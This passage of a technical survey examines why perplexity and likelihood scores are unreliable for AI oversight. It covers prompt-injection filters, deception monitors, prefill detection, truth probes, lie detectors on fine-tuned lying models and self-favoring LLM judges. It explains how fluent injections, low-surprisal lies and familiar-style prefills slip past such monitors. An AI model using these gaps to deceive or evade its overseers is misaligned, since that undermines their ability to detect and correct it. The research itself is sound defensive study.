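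This works if the two parts of an input are independent, both models predict the background equally well, and the random replacements destroy the content but preserve the background's statistics. It also requires choosing how much to replace. Ren and colleagues tuned this amount on a separate set of anomalies, which a user may not have.

Serrà and colleagues use a compressor instead of a second model. They subtract the image's compressed size, in bits per dimension, from its log-loss, and treat a high result as a sign of an anomaly. This difference is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor acting as a model with no preference for any subject. The method assumes that the trained model outperforms the compressor by a wider margin on normal data than on any other data.

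| Correction | Normal data | Anomalies | AUC of likelihood | AUC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background model | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Background model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Background model | DNA of known bacteria | DNA of later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| Compressed size | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Compressed size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.582 | 0.736 |

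Both corrections work best when the anomalies are much simpler than the normal data. They help less with DNA and with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. In the compression experiments, the normal group was the model's training data. New CIFAR-10 images had an AUC of 0.618 against that group after the correction, so part of the 0.736 probably reflects membership in the training set rather than a difference in subject. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same influence of complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and presents a correction for it.

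The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues keeps a single model and flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. For a batch of $m$ inputs, it checks whether

$$\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p_M(x_i)-H\right|\leq\epsilon$$

where $H$ is an estimate of the model's entropy. They set $\epsilon$ by drawing many batches from held-out normal data and measuring how far those batches stray from $H$.

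The test needs several inputs from the same source. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of the pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. It also works only if the anomalies have an unusual average likelihood. When a model trained on clothing scored pictures of letters, their likelihoods almost matched those of the clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of the batches of 25. In the coin example, the test would miss ninety heads followed by ten tails, because the sequence has exactly the expected log-loss despite its very suspicious order.

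### Why a perfect model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model, one that gives the true density, would not solve these failures, because density depends on how the data is represented.

Suppose 75% of the photographs in a collection are spread evenly over the lower half of a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the rest are spread evenly over the upper half. The density is 1.5 in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper half, so bright photographs look more anomalous. If a different camera records the same photographs on a scale that stretches the lower half to cover 0 to 0.9 and squeezes the upper half into 0.9 to 1, the densities become 0.83 and 2.5, and dark photographs look more anomalous. Both sets of densities are correct, and the change of scale neither adds nor removes information.

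Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of scale can give every point almost any density. One such change makes the density uniform, and then every input passes the typicality test too. They conclude that a detector needs an explicit assumption about what anomalies look like. A ratio of two densities does not change with the scale, but choosing the second density means making that assumption.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that likelihood fails on the scales people actually use. Someone with good reasons for measuring brightness in a particular way need not treat every other scale as equally valid. The argument also doesn't apply directly to text, because changing the scale doesn't change the probability of a token sequence. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that text requires similar choices, such as which wordings to count as the same input. Suppose people confirm a meeting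 in 20 equally common ways, with a combined probability of 20%, while an error message always has the same wording and a probability of 2%. The error message is one-tenth as likely as a confirmation if we count by meaning, but twice as likely as any one confirmation if we count by exact wording.

### Perplexity filters for language models

How reliably a language model's perplexity detects anomalies varies widely with the data. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, tested whether the perplexity of summaries written by a model trained on BBC articles revealed that the input came from another source. The AUC was 0.826 for Reddit posts and 0.779 for chat conversations, but 0.529 for a broader collection of news and 0.417 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles had slightly lower perplexity, on average, than summaries of BBC articles.

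This may be because an unfamiliar input can lead to a very familiar output. Hofmann and colleagues mention an earlier finding that models trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". That sentence probably has a low perplexity, although it is useless as a summary. Their own method, which uses the model's internal representation of each token instead of its probabilities, had an AUC of 0.935 on the same summaries.

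Developers have also tried perplexity filters as a defense against prompts that manipulate a model. Some of these prompts contain strings optimized by an algorithm, which look like random fragments of words and code. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000, or 6.9 nats per token. But when the paper tested a perplexity filter on manipulative prompts in fluent language, the filter flagged none in 3,000 trials. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports that its filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings but poorly on readable ones. These filters detect garbled text, so they can miss harmful requests written in fluent language.

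Averaging can hide even a garbled string. If 20 tokens with a loss of 10 nats each appear in a 1,000-token email that otherwise averages 3.0, the average for the whole email is only 3.14. The Gemini report describes computing perplexity over short windows instead. A 20-token window covering the string would average 10 nats, but windows don't help when the loss is low throughout.

### Anomalies that the model has learned to expect

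Repetition in training can make a garbled string look normal. Suppose a software fault has filled thousands of web pages with the same line of scrambled characters. A model that never trained on the line might give it a log-loss of 8.0 nats, while a model that memorized it might give it 0.8. A filter that flags high log-loss would catch the line with the first model but miss it with the second, although the text is identical.

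The complexity correction makes this error worse. Scrambled characters compress badly, so subtracting the compressed size from a low log-loss makes the line look even more normal. With a background model, the result depends on whether that model has also learned the line. If it has not, the likelihood ratio is high and the line looks normal. If it has, the two likelihoods cancel and the line looks anomalous, but so does ordinary text that both models have memorized, such as the Constitution.

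Generated text causes a similar problem without memorization. The detector benchmark *Detecting the Machine* (2026) shows that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo both give generated text lower perplexity than human writing, so an anomaly filter built on either model would rate it as more normal than the human writing around it.

Machine text can also cause the filter to flag a larger share of human text. Suppose an operator always flags the 1% of recent inputs with the highest log-loss. At first, people write all the inputs, so the filter flags 1% of human texts. Later, 80% of the inputs are machine texts with an average log-loss of 1.1 nats. Almost all the texts in the top 1% are still human, but people now write only a fifth of the inputs, so the filter flags about 5% of human texts.

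*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured such a case in systems that look up documents before answering, comparing genuine passages with passages that language models had generated to disrupt the answers. In a collection of financial texts, the planted passages had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1. Using high perplexity to detect planted passages gave an AUC of 0.197, so the usual filter, which removes high-perplexity passages, would mostly have removed genuine ones. In two other collections the AUC was 0.548 and 0.760, so the direction of the difference depended on the collection.

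### Flagging both extremes

An obvious response is to flag suspiciously low log-losses as well. For the company's emails, cutoffs of 1.71 and 4.29 nats keep the false positive rate at 1%. The table compares this two-sided rule with the original cutoff of 4.16, using invented log-losses:

| Input | Log-loss | High cutoff only | Both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 3.0 | Passes | Passes |
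| Harmless email full of part numbers | 4.5 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Fluent harmful request by a person | 3.0 | Passes | Passes |
| New scrambled line | 8.0 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Scrambled line memorized in training | 0.8 | Passes | Flagged |
| Quotation from the Constitution | 0.8 | Passes | Flagged |
| The target model's own output | 0.8 | Passes | Flagged |

The second cutoff flags almost no ordinary emails and catches the memorized scrambled line. But it also flags a harmless quotation and the model's own output, and the score can't distinguish among the three. The rule is useful if the operator wants to inspect everything unusually predictable, but if the operator blocks flagged inputs automatically, it will block standard disclaimers and famous quotations. It also misses the fluent harmful request, whose log-loss is ordinary.

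In real collections, the low cutoff can wrongly flag many more genuine passages. The planted financial passages had perplexities close to their average of 11.4, with a standard deviation of 1.9, while the genuine passages varied widely. An AUC of 0.197 means that about a fifth of the genuine passages had lower perplexity than a typical planted one. A cutoff near 11.4 would catch about half of the planted passages and wrongly flag about a fifth of the genuine ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* also warns that the genuine passages flagged would be the most reliable ones.

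Machine-text detection involves a similar trade-off. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) corrected a detector for how predictable a text would be as human writing. The correction removed the false flags on human text but made the detector worse at recognizing text from different generators.

A two-sided rule also needs a center, which for language models determines which texts look normal. For images, Nalisnick and colleagues got markedly better results when they estimated the entropy from the training data rather than from the model's samples. For a post-trained language model, the center might be 0.8 nats if estimated from samples and 3.0 nats if estimated from training data. A test centered on 0.8 would accept the model's own long outputs, which Mudireddy and colleagues describe as forming their own typical set, and could flag ordinary human writing as anomalous.

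## Deception monitoring and a model's recognition of its own output

A deception monitor can score a model's replies the way an anomaly filter scores inputs. It might use the score to check whether the model wrote the whole reply, because researchers and attackers can both insert a prefill. It might also treat a low-probability reply as a sign of insincerity, on the theory that a model assigns higher probability to what it represents as true than to a lie.

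### What the monitor has to assume

Checking authorship by log-loss works only if the model's own replies score lower than anything another writer might insert. Checking sincerity works only if honest statements score lower than dishonest ones. Suppose a monitor flags replies above 1.0 nats per token and receives five replies with these invented scores:

| Reply | Writer | True? | Log-loss | Flagged? |
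|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answer | The model | Yes | 0.3 | No |
| "People use only 10% of their brains" | The model | No | 0.2 | No |
| Correct list of unusual part numbers | The model | Yes | 2.5 | Yes |
| False claim in a person's own words | A person | No | 2.4 | Yes |
| Famous disclaimer that doesn't apply here | A person | No | 0.2 | No |

When used to check authorship, the monitor wrongly flags the part numbers and misses the inserted disclaimer. It also misses the myth about brains when used to check truth, because the model has processed that myth so often that the words are easy to predict. Flagging very low scores as well would catch the disclaimer, but it would also flag the model's own routine answers.

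Lies that the model composes itself are a more basic problem. When a model samples at temperature 1, the surprisal of its output equals its entropy on average, regardless of content. Suppose a company instructs a sales assistant to hide a product's fault, and the model then says "no known faults" with probability 0.9 and admits the fault with probability 0.1. The lie has a surprisal of 0.11 nats and the admission 2.30, so a monitor that flags high-surprisal replies would flag the honest one.

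The monitor could instead score the reply without the instruction, which would probably make the lie more surprising. This works only if the pressure to lie comes from the prompt, because there is no instruction to remove if training taught the model to lie.

### Entropy on a model's own replies

G. and Lindsey tested whether models process their own replies differently from other text, measuring entropy rather than surprise. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, and the two distributions barely overlapped.

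The replies and web pages in this comparison also differed in subject and style, and only the replies had the formatting that marks an assistant's turn. In a closer comparison, five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model simply wrote unusually predictable prose, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

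When the questions and format were matched, the average advantage for a model's own text was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats, even in the largest models. Authorship probably accounts for a small part of the gap between 0.02 and 1.74, although averages and medians are not directly comparable. Formatting accounts for some of the rest. Marking a text as the assistant's turn lowered Llama's entropy further, but formatting had only a modest effect on its base version.

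The advantage grew steadily with size across eleven models in four size classes. To find which training stage produces it, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example replies, direct preference optimization trains it to favor the better of two replies, and the last stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

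| Training so far | Own text as the assistant's turn | Own text as the user's turn or without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No advantage | No advantage |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than on other models' text | Higher entropy than on other models' text |
| Preference optimization | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

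The first two stages don't train the model on replies it has just generated. A model can therefore come to process its own text differently without being trained on it. G. and Lindsey say they cannot fully explain why.

When G. and Lindsey told all five models to write as pirates or as scientists, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. In a separate test of eight personas, run only on Llama, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and processed the text as its default assistant.

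### How surprise changes the next prediction

One possible cause is that unsurprising input makes a model more confident about what comes next. G. and Lindsey tested this by holding a context fixed and adding a single token to it. They chose the token from different ranks of the model's own prediction, so that some additions were expected and others surprising. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $S$ the token's surprisal and $H'$ the entropy after it, the results approximately followed a straight line:

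$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text, and the post-trained model at the start of a reply. A token less surprising than expected lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and one more surprising than expected raised it. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of a reply, where entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

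To find the cause inside the model, they then grouped its activations (the numbers it computes for each token) by how surprising the latest token was, and averaged each group. Pushing the activations toward the average for surprising tokens raised output entropy, and pushing them toward the average for unsurprising tokens lowered it. The activations also track entropy, but pushing along the averages for entropy changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats, over a range of 0.93 nats. The model's representation of surprise therefore affects its confidence, while its representation of entropy seems to have almost no effect.

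### Whether memorized text would look the same

G. and Lindsey ask how a model distinguishes its own output from memorized data, which also yields low entropy. They do not test this, because none of their experiments uses text selected for being memorized. The exchange among five models compares each model's replies with those of other models, and all of these replies are new text.

In another control, G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with replies from a small Qwen model, keeping the target model and chat format the same. The directions in the target's activations that track surprise and entropy were then nearly unrelated to those found on its own replies. The activations may therefore contain information about authorship that entropy alone does not. But the Qwen replies were probably also less familiar to the target, so either the change of author or the lower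 familiarity could explain the result. Putting a memorized speech in the assistant's turn would separate these explanations, because a person wrote the speech but it has low surprise for the target.

The rule for surprise gives a reason to expect a model to confuse memorized text with its own output. In the earlier example of a memorized word with a probability of 0.91, the entropy is 0.50 nats and the surprisal is 0.09, so the relative excess is −0.81. With an invented slope of 0.2, each such word would cut the next entropy by 16%, leaving aside the rule's constant. The excess averages zero on the model's own output at temperature 1, so the slope term would lower entropy more on memorized text than on the model's own. The constant depends on the chat format, and inserted text can have the same format as the model's output.

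For a monitor, low entropy in a reply is better evidence that the text is familiar to the model than that the model wrote it. A difference of 0.1 to 0.4 nats between averages also doesn't show how often the entropy of a single reply would identify its author, and G. and Lindsey don't report error rates for that decision.

### Asking a model about a prefill

A monitor can also ask the model directly whether someone inserted part of its reply. G. and Lindsey studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers this question, using pairs of prompts. Each pair had an open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis.

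The post-trained model usually settled on one topic for an open prompt. Over 50 attempts at each of eight open prompts, its choices were more concentrated than the base model's on all eight. Starting the answer with "Haggis is" therefore usually conflicts with the topic the model would have chosen, and the model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the specific request for haggis. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but its abstract and argument support this direction.) The inserted words came from the model's own answer to the specific prompt, so the difference in entropy depended on whether they fitted the current prompt.

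Next, G. and Lindsey told the model that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and had it give a verdict after answering. A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them to predict later ones. To find out what the verdict depends on, after the answer was complete, they replaced the stored results for the open prompt with those for the specific one and left the answer's text unchanged.

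For the five topics in the main test, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterward it fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, because the stored prompt now called for the inserted topic. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a topic and the replacement made the prompt call for another, the model wrongly reported a prefill for all eight topics, though for some only when the replacement began at a particular moment.

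The verdict thus depends on comparing the reply with what the prompt led the model to intend. To test whether surprise affects the verdict, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions tracking surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. An explicit report of a prefill therefore uses a different mechanism from the fall in entropy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check of earlier intentions against the text produced, and suggests that it could explain how models recognize their own output.

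This mechanism might catch some familiar prefills that log-loss misses. If a user asks for a recipe and the reply begins with the preamble to the US Constitution, log-loss is low after the first few words, but the text doesn't fit the prompt. The mechanism would not help if the user had asked for the preamble, because the prefill would then match what the model would have written.

### How well current models detect prefills

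In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how well newer models can tell their own text from text inserted by someone else. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written that text.

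When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned its own text. Under the strongest prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models in advance that prefills were possible also raised detection but made them disown more of their own text.

Style strongly affected these reports. Anthropic's models were much more likely to notice the inserted reasoning when another model had rephrased it, and imitating the target's earlier replies made detection less likely. Both results fit a check for familiarity, since text in the model's own style should have a lower log-loss, but they fit a check for style equally well. Wang and colleagues did not measure log-loss or examine the models' activations.

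A model can also resist a prefill without reporting it. In some replies, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but said that it had written the inserted text. This happened mostly when the insertion argued against that preference. Across all eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, so a monitor can't use resistance as evidence that the model noticed the insertion.

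Accidental clues affected the results in more realistic settings. Some models were more likely to identify successful programming attempts as their own than failed ones. In another test, the software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for denying that it wrote the messages. A more controlled test replaced single turns in ordinary conversations, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, detected the replacements with an AUC of 0.80. When researchers only asked models to continue those conversations, almost none mentioned the replaced turn.

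### Naming the author of a finished text

Models do much worse when they have to identify the author of a finished text outside its original conversation. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. Each model then chose the author of every text from a list of the ten. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and the models scored between 10% and 11%.

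On the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. In their written reasoning, models often associated good writing with a few well-known developers, and GPT-5 once ruled itself out by saying that GPT-5 was unreleased.

The models also answered a simpler question, whether they had written a given text. They averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always saying no. Telling them which ten models were involved hardly helped.

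These results don't contradict the fall in entropy on a model's own text. Bai and colleagues tested what models report, and a model can fail to report information it has. Its report can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to recognition, such as the model not knowing its own name. The task lacked the mismatch between prompt and reply that Llama's prefill reports depend on. The models tested are also old by now. Current models distinguish human from machine writing very well, as *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* found, but distinguishing their own text from that of similar models is a different task.

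Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether a model's claims to have written a text follow perplexity. They showed the model single texts and asked whether it had written them. It gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's in 52% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the collection. Its own texts had much lower perplexity than the human ones in all four collections, so a perplexity rule would usually have done better. When the model instead chose between two texts, its choices correlated with perplexity at 0.16 at most, often in the opposite direction from what a perplexity rule would predict.

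Part of the model's apparent skill came from differences in text length. Its texts were longer than the human texts in three of the four collections, and trimming all texts to the same length largely removed its ability to tell its own from those of other post-trained models. Other superficial features may have a similar effect. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), which reviews the conflicting results, describes a "quality heuristic" in which a model identifies the text it rates more highly as its own.

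### Judges that favor familiar text

Likelihood is more clearly connected to how models rate text. Developers often use a language model to judge models' replies, and these judges tend to favor their own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this on pairs of chatbot replies that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

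To test whether judges favor their own replies because they wrote them or because the text is familiar, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity under the judge. Most of the judges favored the lower-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. At a given difference, four of the six judges chose the lower-perplexity reply about as often when another model had written it as when they had written it themselves. Judges could therefore favor their own replies because those replies are familiar.

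The analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because its developer did not provide the probabilities. Later results suggest familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) grouped replies by perplexity and used a ratio in which values above 1 indicate self-preference. Among the most familiar quarter of replies, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on medical questions. On programming tasks, it reached 1.88 for replies the judge recognized as its own.

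*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) held the text constant and changed only the stated author. In one comparison, judges gave their own text an average score of 5.16 when the label was correct and 4.60 when it named another model. Because the texts were identical, perplexity can't explain the difference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, so that difference accounts for at most 16% of the variation in preference.

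Perplexity has been found to influence judges, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that it barely predicts claims of authorship. G. and Lindsey suggest that separate mechanisms could explain both findings. A judge's rating might depend on perplexity, while an explicit claim of authorship depends on something else.

A language model that checks replies for deception is also a judge, so it might trust an often-repeated falsehood partly because the wording is familiar. This is a plausible extension of these results, but the judges compared quality, not honesty, and the experiments did not test memorized text separately.

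### Separating truth from probable text

Other monitors examine the model's activations instead of its text. A common tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If true statements are usually likely under the model and false ones unlikely, a probe trained to detect truth may learn to detect likelihood instead.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between the truth of simple, templated statements and their log-probability under LLaMA-2-70B. For statements about which country a city is in, the correlation was 0.85, but adding "not" to the statements changed it to −0.63. For translations of Spanish words, it went from 0.95 to −0.89.

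For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", a model might give "France" a probability of 0.3 and "Japan" 0.01. The final word then has a surprisal of 1.20 nats in the false statement and 4.61 in the true one. A monitor that flags statements with high surprisal would flag the true statement and accept the false one.

Marks and Tegmark also built a collection of 10,000 texts that made no factual claim. Each ended with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these texts learns to detect only likelihood. Such a probe was accurate on the plain Spanish translations, but worse than chance on some collections where true statements tend to be unlikely. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized much better, so the models represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

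A further experiment makes the separation less clean. One type of probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

If the model uses this direction to represent truth, adding $\theta$ to its activations on a false statement should make the model label the statement true, and subtracting it from those on a true statement should do the reverse. In the likelihood collection, the likely and unlikely texts take the place of true and false statements. On the plain Spanish translations, the shifts had these effects, where 1 would be a complete reversal:

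| Texts used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely texts | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The likelihood direction was weaker but surprisingly effective. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the translations, and they leave open why a direction that classifies so poorly works this well. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief. A probe that passed all their tests might still classify as true the claim that people use only 10% of their brains.

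### Lie detectors trained on other writers' replies

Researchers often train lie detectors on statements or replies that the target model did not write, then apply them to the model's own replies. If a detector is sensitive to authorship or familiarity, it should make more errors on the model's own replies than on text like its training data.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) measured this change in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used 65,000 situations in which an assistant has sensitive information, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply written by people or by other models. A linear probe trained and tested on these replies separated the truthful from the deceptive ones with an AUC above 0.98 for every target model. They then had the target models write truthful and deceptive replies to the same situations.

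The probe trained on other writers' replies did much worse on the target model's own replies. When the target had 8 billion parameters and the threshold was set to catch nearly all lies, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies. Training the probe on the target's own replies kept false positives low for the 70-billion-parameter model, at least until the threshold had to catch more than 90% of lies.

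Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the errors to a mismatch between training and test data. Two of their other results support this broader explanation over familiarity. At 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on the target's own replies did almost as badly on other writers' replies, so the problem occurs in both directions. Changing the subject matter had a similar effect without the same change in authorship. Probes for Qwen models trained on a different set of prepared statements flagged more than 30% of truthful replies when set to catch 90% of lies.

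The replies also differed in length and style, and they were not quite natural output because the researchers had prompted the targets to lie and then filtered the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not compare false positives with log-loss. The activations that G. and Lindsey examine change direction between a model's own replies and another model's. This change could disrupt a probe, but those activations track surprise and entropy rather than truth.

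### Falsehoods that training has made routine

A model trained to lie is the closest experimental case to a well-rehearsed falsehood. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared detectors on models prompted to lie and on models fine-tuned to hide something. One fine-tuned model assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine French word endings, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

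Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The median results were:

| Detector | Trained on | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations on statements from a dataset | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model says whether its last reply was a lie | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

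Training on other writers' text does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Only the Apollo probe was trained that way, yet the unrelated-questions classifier, trained on conversations with the model's own replies, lost just as much. Authorship may still play some part, because the Did-You-Lie probe also learned from the model's own replies and kept the most accuracy.

The threshold explains some of the decline. On trained lies, the Apollo probe's AUC was 0.75, well above chance, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies to instructions, and most of the hidden lies scored below it. The type of lie also mattered, since the Apollo probe and the classifier did poorly on the secret about gender even when a prompt, rather than training, made the model lie.

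None of these detectors uses the log-loss of the suspect reply. Fine-tuning a model on denials would normally lower their log-loss, so a monitor that flags replies with high log-loss would probably miss them too. Cooney and colleagues did not test this.

Under their definition, a model lies only if it states something false while believing otherwise. A model trained to call the sky green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, which is close to recitation. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise. A language model that examined this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though selecting replies this way favored it.

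Cooney and colleagues suggest that probes may improve by using more than one layer of the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on six layers and reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that the model does not put into words.

### Where the confound has been demonstrated

The most direct evidence is about truth rather than deception. Likelihood can rank falsehoods above truths among Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, but researchers wrote those statements, so no model was trying to deceive. Likelihood also fails to detect lies that a model samples itself. This follows from the equality of average surprise and entropy, so the only thing to confirm by experiment is how the model sampled.

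Memorized text has a low log-loss, so a monitor that treats low log-loss as proof that the model wrote a text should also accept a memorized prefill. This is an inference. Neither G. and Lindsey nor Wang and colleagues inserted memorized human text into a reply to see whether a monitor, or the model itself, would mistake it for the model's own.

Experiments have shown that detectors that use activations make errors, but not why. Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison could help identify the cause if the truthful replies by other writers matched the target's own in length and subject but varied in log-loss. Familiarity would be the likely cause if false positives varied with log-loss regardless of who wrote the reply, but not if they depended on the writer when log-loss was equal.

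## Evidence that can settle what likelihood leaves open

To determine whether a low-scoring text is memorized or generated, an investigator needs information that depends on one cause and not the other. Bayes' rule shows how much such information is worth. If $s$ is the score and $E$ is the extra evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{memorized}\mid s,E)}{P(\text{generated}\mid s,E)}=\frac{P(\text{memorized})}{P(\text{generated})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{memorized})}{P(s\mid\text{generated})}\times\frac{P(E\mid s,\text{memorized})}{P(E\mid s,\text{generated})}$$

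In the publisher's pile where 10% of the texts are memorized, a score of 0.8 leaves the odds that a text is memorized at one to nine, because the middle ratio is 1. Suppose the publisher then finds a word-for-word copy of the text in the training data, and that such copies exist for all memorized texts but only 1% of generated ones. The last ratio is then 100, which raises the probability that the text is memorized from 10% to 92%.

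A publication date can sometimes settle whether a model composed a text. If a speech was in print before the model existed, the model did not compose it, although a chatbot may still have produced the copy being examined.

### Searching the training data

The most direct evidence of memorization is the text's presence in the training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models. Their tool finds the stretches of a text that occur word for word in the data and retrieves documents containing them. The largest index covered about 6 trillion tokens, took up 52 terabytes and needed at least 60,000 hours of processor time to build.

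Whether a passage matches the training data doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, but a short match is weak evidence of memorization. When Barmina and colleagues had the models continue ordinary sentences, the longest stretch that each continuation shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens, so a match of 15 tokens is normal for newly generated text. A match of 100 tokens in distinctive prose is strong evidence that the words came from the training data or a common source.

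Even a long match doesn't show whether a model produced a particular copy. In three of four combinations of model and data, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, when given no prompt or a single common word as when given the openings of training documents. Most of this text was duplicated licenses, code and templates, so a license found by the search may still be the model's output.

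Failing to find a text in the training data is weaker evidence against memorization than it seems. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 152,000 training sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

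Liu and colleagues chose a few of the surviving sequences at random and found near-copies of every one. An exact search misses a copy if even a comma or date has changed. This probably matters most for standard documents that circulate in many versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found that many of the sequences the model could complete were licenses and other boilerplate.

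When Liu and colleagues deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new model completed only about 1% of the sequences. The sequences it still completed were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, so an exact completion does not prove that a model was trained on the sequence either.

A developer could also hide training data from an exact search. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered versions of a recent text in which random tokens replaced about half of the original ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then completed the original word for word. An investigator should therefore search for approximate matches too, but this requires access to the training data, which most developers do not publish.

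### Watermarks

A watermark provides evidence that a model generated a text. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use the previous token to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. The generator then adds a constant $\delta$ to the scores of the green tokens, which makes it choose them more often. A secret key can prevent outsiders from reproducing the split.

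To test a text, the provider reproduces the lists and counts the green tokens. If the green list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know the lists should use green tokens at about that rate. For $G$ green tokens among $T$, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

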